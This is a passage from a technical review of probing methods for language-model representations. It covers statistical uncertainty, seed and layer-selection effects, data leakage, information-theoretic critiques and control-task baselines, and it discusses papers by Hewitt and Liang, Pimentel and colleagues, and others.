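| 30.8% (unrelated errors) | 1.8 points | 1.3 | 0.25 | about 6,000 |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 4.0 | 0.046 | about 2,000 |
| 4% | 0.6 points | 10.0 | 0.002 | about 800 |

The same two accuracies can therefore be weak or strong evidence. Readers can't tell which if a paper reports only the accuracies.

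These formulas assume that items are independent, but tokens from one text are not. They share a topic, a style and often the same words, and one misread clause can cause several errors. If each sentence has m tokens, and the correctness of two tokens from the same sentence has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 sentences of 25 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.2, which raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.9 points.

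The usual remedy is to resample whole sentences or documents instead of tokens. Lu and colleagues had 48 test items in 16 groups of translations. They similarly resampled whole groups, which gave 95% confidence intervals between 23 and 42 points wide.

### Training the probe again

The random seed matters little for a linear probe trained long enough with weight decay, because the loss has a single minimum and every seed leads to the same probe. Lu and colleagues used no weight decay and stopped after 100 passes through the data. They trained on only 47 items at a time, with vectors of more than a thousand numbers, so many different boundaries could separate the training items perfectly. Accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 6.4 points across three seeds, or about three of the 48 items.

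The seed usually matters less with more data. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained probes to find uncertain passages in text written by language models. Across five seeds, all scored on the same passages, the standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.017 for each model.

A fixed probe can classify the same text differently when the encoder runs at a different numerical precision or batch size (the number of texts it processes together), because both affect how the computer rounds. Khatri (2026) varied both settings in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. For probes that read the end of a prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points, and only 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

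Verdicts changed more often for text that the model was generating, because rounding sometimes changed which token it produced, and the probe was then applied to different text. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched. Much of this did not show up in accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

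### Pretraining the encoder again

Pretraining is expensive, so most studies probe a single released checkpoint. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the training data, and released all 25 encoders.

They also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty from seeds and test items together. It draws 25 encoders at random from the 25, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws test items in the same way, averages the encoders' scores on those items, and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages shows how much the result might change with new encoders and new items. To compare two versions of the same checkpoints, researchers use the same draws for both. If the two sets of encoders come from separate pretraining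 runs, they draw encoders separately from each set but use the same test items for both.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to a classifier that works like a probe: it is trained on frozen BERT vectors to decide whether a pronoun refers to a person in a given occupation. They measured its gender bias as the correlation, over 60 occupations, between its gender preferences and US employment statistics. Accuracy hardly varied between pretraining seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

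Some of this range came from the classifier's seed. When Sellam and colleagues averaged five classifiers for each encoder, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages of five classifiers drawn at random across encoders had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

They then tested whether training on text with swapped gendered pronouns reduces the bias. Continuing to train the existing encoders on such text lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Using the swapped text from the start seemed to help further, with a score of 0.19, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they resampled:

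| What they resampled | p-value for the further reduction |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds supports a claim about these 60 occupations, but the evidence is much weaker for a claim about the training method and occupations in general. Comparing just one encoder of each kind would have given even weaker evidence, because the further reduction of 0.06 is smaller than the usual variation between seeds.

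More recent evidence suggests that probe scores for common linguistic properties are fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Linear probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, gave similar scores and learning curves across seeds. But two of the ten runs at the largest size were unstable and ended with unusually low accuracy on standard benchmarks, so a researcher with only one run of that size could have used an unstable one.

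The layer at which a property appears can vary more between runs than the final accuracy does. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied a looped transformer that runs the same four layers eight times, for 32 layer steps in total. The model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and names the node a given number of steps from a starting node. On four-step questions, a probe could first read the answer halfway through the network, after 16 layer steps, in only one of five training runs. It took 20 layer steps in two runs, 28 in one and 32 in one. The runs that took 28 or fewer all answered every question correctly.

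### How many labelled examples a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how much data researchers need to tell two probing set-ups apart. They ran McNemar's test on many samples of the test data and calculated the statistical power, which is the share of samples where the test found a difference. Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%.

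The number of test items needed to tell two results apart varied greatly between comparisons. On detecting swapped words, 256 items were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy briefly trained on scrambled sentences, a difference of about 13 points. Distinguishing BERT from averaged GloVe vectors on tense took 4,096 items, and 1,024 were not enough. A logistic regression and a small MLP on BERT remained indistinguishable on swapped words even with about 16,400 items, although the same two types of probe did differ on sentence length.

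Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing the amount of training data after a small pilot study:

n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ)/gap²,

where |F| is the number of different probes that the weights can represent, and δ is the accepted probability of error. Because the formula squares the gap, its recommendations are unstable. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the gap in the pilot sample.

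The formula also uses the wrong number of possible probes. A probe with D + 1 weights, each stored as one of 2³² values, can take (2³²)^(D+1) forms, but Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × (D + 1). With the correct number, the formula would require more than 300 times as much data for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. The power measurements don't depend on this formula, so they are the more useful part of the paper.

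Even with plenty of test data, the ranking of encoders can depend on the probe. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, ranked seven sentence encoders on nine tasks, using four types of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples. For each pair of set-ups, they correlated the seven scores:

| Comparison | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
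|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, different training sizes | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| MLP, different training sizes | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Results from logistic regression and the MLP mostly agree, but naive Bayes, which treats every number in the vector as separate evidence, gives very different results. The averages may understate the agreement because Eger and colleagues counted correlations with a p-value above 0.2 as zero, and with seven encoders even a moderate correlation can have a p-value that high.

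Eger and colleagues found that logistic regression with 10,000 examples was the most stable. Results with 2,000 and 100,000 examples agreed least with those at other sizes, but these two sizes are the ends of the range, so they also differ most from the rest. They warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a "region of truth", since several set-ups can agree and still be wrong.

### Choosing the best layer

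Luck raises the highest score over many layers, and it does so more when the test set is small. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 50%, with independent errors. On average, the highest of the 32 scores will be about 2.1 standard errors above 50%, which is 53% with 1,000 test items and 65% with 48. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the real effect is usually smaller.

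*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reporting only the best layer's score inflates probe accuracy. It covered 16 language models and eleven tasks, such as identifying a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task and probes at 12 layers. To get a fairer estimate, the study divided the examples into three parts and scored each part using the layer that had done best on the other two. The highest accuracy over all layers exceeded this estimate by only 0.1 to 1.9 points per task.

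A similar check in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is less informative. It compares probes whose settings the researchers chose within the training data with probes that always use eight dimensions, and finds AUC differences of +0.005 and −0.026. The paper concludes that its choice of settings did not inflate the scores. But the comparison does not show how choosing the best-scoring setting would have affected them, because a fixed setting's score can be inflated only if the researchers picked that setting after seeing the same data. The differences are also smaller than the standard deviation between test folds, about 0.04 to 0.05.

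The safest approach is to choose the layer before using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation on the training set, so the choice cannot bias the scores on the evaluation sets. A separate validation set also works if it is large enough. In *PRISM* (2026), one model's validation set contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. The choice of layer therefore depended heavily on those two examples, and the paper warns against treating the validation scores as confirmation.

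The rule for choosing a layer can also change the size of an effect. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much AUROC drops when probes trained on textbook-style medical text are tested on other styles. The drop was 0.095 with the best layer for each style, 0.080 with the best single layer for all styles, and 0.160 with the best layer for textbook text. Only the last rule requires no labelled examples of the other styles. With all three rules, the drop was smaller than the 0.21 drop from switching to a different corpus.

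When researchers compare a probe with the model's own answers, they have to choose settings for both. At one shared setting, Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 83.1% of the time, while the model named it 37.7% of the time. When the researchers chose the layer and strength of the alteration to suit the model's answers, the model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. Its low score at the shared setting is therefore not evidence that it is generally unable to locate the alteration.

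### Leaks through the split

A random split can put closely related examples in both the training and test sets. Sesodia and colleagues first split 25,000 questions at random, using 80% for training. In their data, five questions share each prompt and its list of links, so nearly every test question had at least one question from the same prompt in the training set.

Some of these were identical questions. All five asked for the same number of steps, and the researchers drew each starting node at random from the 16, so the chance that a test question had an exact duplicate in the training set was 1 − (1 − 0.8/16)⁴, or about 19%. A probe could answer such a question by memorising the duplicate's answer.

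Sesodia and colleagues later split the data by whole prompt, using 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. They repeated the probes on one looped model, and each step of the path became readable at almost the same layer as before. The small differences may come from the later probes reading every layer instead of every fourth. They did not repeat all of the earlier probes, so some of their results still use the random split of questions.

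Probes on an untrained looped model provide another check. With the random split of questions, their accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of chance (1/16, or 6.25%). It should have been higher if duplicates had been easy to exploit. The check is not conclusive, because training may make duplicates easier to recognise.

The shuffled-label control is harder to explain. Its probes reached accuracies of up to 0.19, three times chance, and the paper gives no reason. Random variation in the test sample is far too small to account for this. With 5,000 test questions, the standard error at chance is 0.34 percentage points, and it would be only 0.77 points even if the probe always got all five questions from a prompt right or all five wrong. Unequal label frequencies are also an unlikely cause, because the randomly drawn cycles and starting nodes make all 16 nodes about equally common.

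A faulty shuffle could explain why the control scored above chance. If about 14% of the labels had kept their link to the correct node, a probe that read the node perfectly would score 0.19. Testing the control probe on its training questions would also raise its score above chance, because a probe with more than 4,000 weights can partly memorise 20,000 labels. However, the paper describes its scores as held-out accuracy.

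The researchers may instead have shuffled only the training labels and scored the control against the correct test labels. If the model's activations form 16 tight groups, one for each node, a probe trained on shuffled labels may assign a single arbitrary node to each group. On average, one of the 16 groups would get its correct node by luck, for an accuracy of 1/16. In about 7% of shuffles, three or more groups would, for an accuracy of at least 3/16, or 0.19. Adding test questions would barely reduce this variation, because all questions in a group are right or wrong together.

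Repeating the shuffle would help to distinguish these explanations. If the control's average over many draws falls to 1/16, the excess was luck in particular draws, but if it stays higher, the shuffle or the scoring is at fault. The excess affects the paper's results only slightly. Sesodia and colleagues count a node as readable when selectivity reaches 0.5, which requires an accuracy of 0.56 with a control at chance and 0.69 with a control at 0.19. A high control score could make a node first count as readable at a later layer, but it could not make an unreadable node look readable.

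## Is "the probe learned the task" a real alternative?

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks because a high probe score might mean either that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe "just learned the task". In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that a researcher who measures information has no reason to separate these two possibilities and should always use the most accurate probe available.

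### The mutual-information argument

Their first premise is that probing estimates mutual information, which is how much a representation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to send someone a label if they know only how common each label is. H(T | R) is the average number still needed if they also know the representation and how probable each label is given it. For English parts of speech, with 16 possible labels, Pimentel and colleagues estimate H(T) at 3.61 bits.

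Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t | r), so researchers can't calculate H(T | R) directly. A probe supplies approximate probabilities q(t | r) instead. Its average log loss, or cross-entropy, is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, so the probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

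I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits in English, so the representation contains at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A probe with a lower loss would give a higher bound, closer to the true value. On a large enough test set, no probe can overstate the information, however many layers it has, so restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

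Suppose a probe has learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun. It can use this on new sentences only if the representation encodes that the word is "dog". The representation then contains information about the part of speech, because the word itself does. The probe has learned the task and the representation contains the information, so Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy.

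The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the first premise. Mutual information depends only on how often each representation occurs with each label. It is the same whether the encoder learned to give nouns similar vectors or the probe learned the label of every noun from the annotations, but researchers who want to know what the encoder learned need to distinguish these two cases.

### Control functions and gain

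Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline. Instead of random labels, they propose a control function c, which removes information from the representation. Applying a function to data can't add information (the data-processing inequality), so I(T; R) is at least as large as I(T; c(R)). They call the difference the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Each of their control functions replaces a vector with a fixed one for its word, keeping only the word type. The gain is then the information that the representation adds beyond the word type. Conditional probing later estimated a version of this gain that counts only the information a given kind of probe can use.

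Pimentel and colleagues need to assume that BERT's vectors are all unique, because a function can identify a word from its vector only if no two words ever share one. They never have to build this function, because the text already shows which word it is. They train one probe on BERT's vectors and another on static word vectors, then subtract the BERT probe's loss from the static probe's loss.

Under the same assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence S. With perfect probes, the gain over the word type W would be I(T; S | W), the information about the property that the rest of the sentence adds to the word. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this gain depends on the language and not on BERT. An untrained encoder that gives each sentence different vectors would have the same gain, so mutual information can't measure what training achieved.

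### BERT against word vectors

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using two control functions. One replaces each word with its fastText vector, a static word vector that also draws on spelling. The other, called one-hot, gives each word type its own vector, which starts out random and which the researchers trained along with the probe. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table shows part-of-speech results for four of the languages, in bits:

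| Language | H(T) | Loss, BERT | Loss, fastText | Gain over fastText | Loss, one-hot | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the label entropy in each. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, because the word alone usually determines the tag.

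They also probed for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, with the largest gain, 0.55 bits, in English. They describe this as at most 12% more information, but that is a percentage of the total label entropy, 4.48 bits. The fastText probe left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText.

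The negative gains in Tamil and Turkish are impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the limited training data, which left the BERT probe further from the true probabilities than the fastText probe.

A bigger problem is that the experiment was meant to measure information, but its results depend heavily on how easily a probe can use that information. The two control functions, fastText and one-hot vectors, both identify the word as long as different words have different vectors. They therefore contain the same information about its part of speech, and the true gain should be the same for both. In Turkish, the estimates differ by 0.65 bits, which is larger than either gain. That difference can only come from how well the probes learned from each kind of vector. Unlike one-hot vectors, fastText vectors help a probe with words that are missing from its training data.

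### Ease of extraction

Researchers who prefer simple probes usually want to know how easily a probe can extract a property, which mutual information doesn't measure. For example, a language might have 10,000 equally common sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present. One encoder represents every past-tense sentence as 1 and every present-tense sentence as 0. Another gives each sentence an arbitrary serial number. Both representations contain one bit of information about tense, the maximum possible.

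A probe trained on 100 of the sentences can learn what the 1 and the 0 stand for and then label all the others correctly. With serial numbers, a probe trained on the same 100 sentences learns the tense of only those sentences. All of its information about tense comes from its training labels, so "the probe learned the task" describes a real difference between the two cases, even though the mutual information is identical.

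Pimentel and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract than it is from the sentence itself, and they recommend that future work study ease of extraction instead of information or probe size. They did not try to measure ease of extraction, and they warn that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a single hidden layer can represent very complicated functions if it is wide enough. They also accept that simple probes may show whether information has a structure that other systems can easily use. Later work also distinguishes information content from ease of extraction, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls "different objects".

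The effort can differ greatly even for the same representation. When Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from GPT-2's activations, trying candidate tokens in random order took 65 minutes on average, while a gradient-guided search got the same result in 28 seconds.

Researchers often use linear probes to measure how easily a property can be extracted from a representation, but Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that a property can be easy to extract without being linearly decodable. If the boundary between two classes is curved, a small nonlinear probe may learn it from a few examples, while a linear probe can't represent it. They propose scoring each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability the probe assigns to all the observed labels, averaged over a prior on its weights. The score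 is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or if it could have fitted almost any labels equally well.

Immer and colleagues then compare representations using the best probe for each. Across 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than trained ones. But fastText scored higher than BERT on some tasks about word forms and grammar.

### Information after a limited number of examples

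Pimentel developed a different answer with Ryan Cotterell, another author of the 2020 paper. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replace the ideal probe, which knows the true probabilities, with one that has seen only N labelled examples, d_N. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Both terms are expected losses on new examples. The first is the loss of a predictor that uses only how often each label occurred in the N examples, and the second is the loss of a probe that also receives the representation. Pimentel and Cotterell choose the starting assumptions so that the difference is zero when N is zero. As N grows, the difference approaches the ordinary mutual information if some setting of the probe's weights gives the true probabilities. Otherwise it approaches the usable information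 for that kind of probe.

The quantity from 2020 is therefore the value the curve reaches at its end, and ease of extraction is how fast the curve rises. In the language of 10,000 sentences, a probe trained on 100 examples would extract almost one bit from the encoder that outputs the tense, but at most 0.01 bits from the serial numbers. The two curves would meet only after the probe had seen nearly every sentence.

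Unlike ordinary mutual information, the Bayesian version can be negative. Suppose T and R are two unrelated coin flips, but the probe's prior assigns a probability of 2/3 to their matching. Its expected loss is 1.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for ignoring R, so the representation contributes −0.08 bits. The data-processing inequality also fails, so an encoder can add Bayesian information by making a property easier to learn.

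Pimentel and Cotterell measured these curves in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets from a single example to a whole corpus. For English dependency labels, the curves for BERT and two related encoders were negative when data was scarce, because the probes overfitted, while fastText was already useful. With plenty of data, ALBERT, one of the two related encoders, was the most informative. For English parts of speech, random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly came close to it, as expected if both only identify the word.

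The results still depend on the type of probe and its starting assumptions. Pimentel and Cotterell found it too hard to compute an average over all possible weights, so they used the single most probable set. In practice, their curves show how well ordinary regularised probes predict new examples after different amounts of training.

Voita and Titov's online codelength addresses the same concern, because a property that is harder to learn needs a longer code. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, their probe was more accurate on the random labels of a control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the code for the random labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the parts of speech.

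### Two terms in the loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. Rearranged, these give

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

According to Zhu and Rudzicz, a low loss can therefore have two causes. The mutual information may be high, meaning that the representation is rich, or the KL divergence may be low, meaning that the probe has learned the task.

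The equation is correct, but a low divergence can't bring the loss far below H(T) unless the mutual information is high. If the representation contained no information about the label, even a perfect probe would have a loss of H(T), the same as guessing from the label frequencies.

The KL divergence matters when a researcher compares two representations that contain the same information, as BERT and an untrained encoder do under the uniqueness assumption. Any difference between their losses must then come from this term, which measures how well the probe used that information, given the amount of training data. The dichotomy still makes sense as a question about how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues' concession leads to the same question.

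Zhu and Rudzicz also conclude that a low loss is not enough to identify a good probe and that researchers need a control. Their equation doesn't support this if the aim is to estimate the information in one representation. With the representation fixed, H(T) and I(T; R) are the same for every probe, so the probe with the lowest loss also has the lowest divergence.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) tries to show that a probe didn't learn the task itself, based on how many bits its weights can store. N unpredictable yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so a probe with far fewer bits in its weights can't memorise them. By this bound, a linear probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each could get at most about 65% of a million random labels right. The paper infers that a higher training accuracy must come from information in the model's own parameters.

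The bound excludes a memorised list, but not a simple spelling rule. A probe can store such a rule in a few weights and apply it to a million examples, even if the encoder has preserved only the spelling of each word.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe. Belinkov's survey repeats this claim, describing the two as almost equivalent in theory and in practice. To compare the two methods, Zhu and Rudzicz measure selectivity using log loss instead of accuracy, subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task.

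Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. The best possible loss on the control task is then the entropy of the random labels, which is the same for every probe. For control functions, they assume that the altered representation contains no information about the real label. The best possible loss is then H(T), which is also the same for every probe. Under these assumptions, both criteria subtract the real task's loss from a constant, so they rank probes in the same order as that loss alone.

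But in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the label is a function of the word, and the word can usually be recovered from the representation. Their probes could not have reached high control accuracy if the labels were independent of the representation. The assumption about control functions also fails. In English, a probe on fastText vectors accounted for 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of part-of-speech entropy, and Pimentel and colleagues chose this control because it keeps the information that the word itself provides.

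If the representation identifies every word, the control label C has no remaining uncertainty, and selectivity in log loss becomes

KL_C − KL_T − H(T | R),

where KL_C and KL_T are the probe's divergences on the control task and the real task. With perfect probes, both divergences are zero, so selectivity is zero or negative. The gain with perfect probes is I(T; S | W), which is zero or positive. The two criteria therefore measure different things. Selectivity can be positive only if the probe has trouble learning the random labels, and the proof dismisses the term that reflects this trouble as irrelevant.

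The independence assumption would hold if every token had its own random label. Zhu and Rudzicz describe their experimental labels only as a uniform random sample, drawn once before all experiments. But a control with a new label for each token would be a label permutation, which can't measure how well a probe memorises words.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the equivalence on multilingual BERT, with more than 10,000 probe settings and four seeds for each. They calculated rank correlations between selectivity in accuracy, as Hewitt and Liang define it, and the gain. For comparison, they correlated the accuracy and log-loss versions of each criterion:

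| Language | Selectivity and gain | Two versions of selectivity | Two versions of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They conclude that the criteria "highly agree" because the first column is similar to the other two, which they regard as strong baselines. But all these correlations are weak. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, selectivity and gain would rank two randomly chosen probes in the same order only 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated criteria. We would also expect some correlation because both criteria include the probe's performance on the real task.

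The weak correlations in the last two columns show that even switching from accuracy to log loss changes the ranking almost completely. Zhu and Rudzicz find that some training choices work well under both criteria, such as using a little weight decay and training for at least 24,000 steps. But this overlap is too limited for a researcher choosing between particular probes to substitute one criterion for the other.

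### The same problem with interventions

Researchers who intervene on the network still face the question of how powerful their tools may be. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that the network might be running and learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then use the map to swap the value of a variable between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's would.

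In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They tested this with sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". With nonlinear maps, swapping activations between sentences had the predicted effect 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

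Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, but they found that as training progressed, simpler maps could match the Pythia models to the algorithm perfectly.

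## When two baselines give opposite answers

Researchers use untrained encoders and control tasks to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Two papers applied both baselines to the same probes, and in each paper the ranking of the results depended on which baseline was used.

### ELMo's second layer and an untrained encoder

Hewitt and Liang trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo's two recurrent layers and on an untrained encoder. The untrained encoder kept ELMo's trained, spelling-based word vectors and passed them through recurrent layers with random weights. The paper reports accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting one from the other gives the control accuracy:

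| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

Layer 2 is about as accurate as the untrained encoder. It is 0.3 points ahead with the linear probe and 0.1 points behind with the MLP, and a 0.1-point gap is about 40 of the 40,117 tokens in the development set. But with both probes, layer 2 is more selective than the untrained encoder and layer 1, although layer 1 is more accurate than layer 2.

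With the linear probe, layer 2's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than the untrained encoder's. Only 0.3 points of that difference come from higher tagging accuracy, and the other 10.5 come from lower accuracy on the random labels.

Hewitt and Liang explain this by word identity, a strong cue for part of speech. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can recognise the word more easily there, which may account for layer 1's higher accuracy. They are more definite when comparing layer 2 with the untrained encoder. They write that probes on layer 2 cannot use word identity as readily, so these probes "must rely on emergent properties of the representation" to reach the same accuracy.

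That conclusion is too strong for the MLP, which gets 88.2% of the random labels right on layer 2 and so can still recognise most words. The conclusion is more plausible for the linear probe, but there is another objection.

### Gaining selectivity by losing words

A representation can become more selective by discarding word identity, without representing the property any better. Suppose an encoder ignored the sentence and replaced each word with a vector for that word's usual tag. A probe would label about 90% of the tokens in the Penn Treebank correctly, like the baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. On the control task, the probe could not tell one noun from another. If every tag covered many equally common words, the probe could do little better than always guess the most common label, which is right about 13% of the time. Selectivity would then be about 77 points, more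 than twice that of ELMo's layer 2, for an encoder that makes no use of context. (In real English it would be lower, because a few words such as "the" dominate their categories.)

ELMo's second layer may do something similar to a lesser degree, blurring the differences between words of the same category while preserving the category. Much of the information about category is already in the trained word vectors. The accuracies fit this explanation as well as they fit Hewitt and Liang's.

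The same pattern appears in newer models. Li and Subramani probed for a word's inflection and for its dictionary form. Accuracy on the dictionary form is a rough measure of how easily a probe can recognise the word. The table shows their linear probes at different depths of two models, with control accuracies worked back from selectivity:

| Model and depth | Inflection: real | Inflection: control | Inflection: selectivity | Dictionary form: real |
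|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, 25% | 98.2% | 51.1% | 47.1 | 80.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, 100% | 95.5% | 27.4% | 68.1 | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 25% | 97.4% | 50.8% | 46.6 | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 50% | 96.3% | 39.8% | 56.5 | 69.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 75% | 97.2% | 50.8% | 46.4 | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 100% | 94.8% | 43.6% | 51.2 | 72.8% |

In DeBERTa, selectivity for inflection rises by 21 points while accuracy falls by 2.7. In Gemma, selectivity and accuracy on the dictionary form move in opposite directions. Selectivity here mostly tracks how hard it is to recognise the word. A researcher who used it to choose the layer that best represents inflection would pick DeBERTa's last layer, where the probe predicts inflection less accurately than it does a quarter of the way through the network.

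### Using a prompt as a probe

The second case concerns the choice between probes. Li and colleagues wanted a probe that learns as little as possible by itself, so they had GPT-2 do the labelling. They gave the frozen network a sentence followed by the word or phrase to label, and restricted its next-token prediction to special tokens that stand for the labels.

Written instructions worked poorly with GPT-2, so Li and colleagues trained a prefix instead. For part-of-speech tagging, the prefix is 200 artificial positions before the text, with vectors that GPT-2 can attend to at every layer. They call the method "model-free" but concede that it still has trained parameters. The prefix has about 3.7 million parameters, because each position has two vectors of 768 numbers in each of 12 layers. A linear probe for their 48 tags has about 37,000.

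They compared prompting with a linear probe on GPT-2's last layer and an MLP on a learned mixture of its layers. They also ran all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with every weight reset to a random value:

| Method | POS: trained | POS: random | Control: trained | Control: random | Selectivity: trained | Selectivity: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% | 19.8 | 5.5 |
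| MLP | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Linear | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% | 40.8 | 3.1 |

Li and colleagues argue that an ideal probe should score low on the random copy, which has learned nothing. By this standard, prompting was the best of the three methods. It scored 13.1% on the random copy, barely above the majority baseline of 12.6%, and it was also the most accurate method on the trained network. The other four tasks gave similar results. For named entities, prompting reached 93.8% on the trained network. On the random copy, it matched the majority baseline of 15.9%, while the MLP reached 35.9%.

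Selectivity on the trained network reverses this ranking. Prompting is the least selective method and the linear probe the most selective.

The choice of method affects what researchers conclude about GPT-2. When Li and colleagues estimated the average depth at which each property is found, the MLP placed parts of speech earliest of the five properties and prompting placed them last. (They measured depth differently for the two methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.)

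### Can only the probe learn a control task?

To explain the contradiction, Li and colleagues questioned the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy also depended on the network, since each method learned the random labels less well from the random copy than from the original. The difference was 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe.

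The premise is partly right, because a probe can learn the random labels only from its training data. But the probe must also recognise each word before it can apply the stored label, which is easier with some representations than with others. Hewitt and Liang mention this requirement when they define control tasks, and they rely on it when they compare ELMo's layers. The GPT-2 results therefore show that control accuracy is not a fixed property of a probe, but they do not invalidate control tasks.

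The low score on the random copy is also weaker evidence for prompting than it appears. A prefix works by steering the network's own computation, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network prevents this. The prefix may therefore memorise a lot on the trained network but almost nothing on the random one. Its 74.5% on the control task, the highest of the three methods, shows that it can memorise on the trained network. In the extreme case, a probe could store a label for every word and still pass the random-network test perfectly by outputting the most common label whenever the activations looked random.

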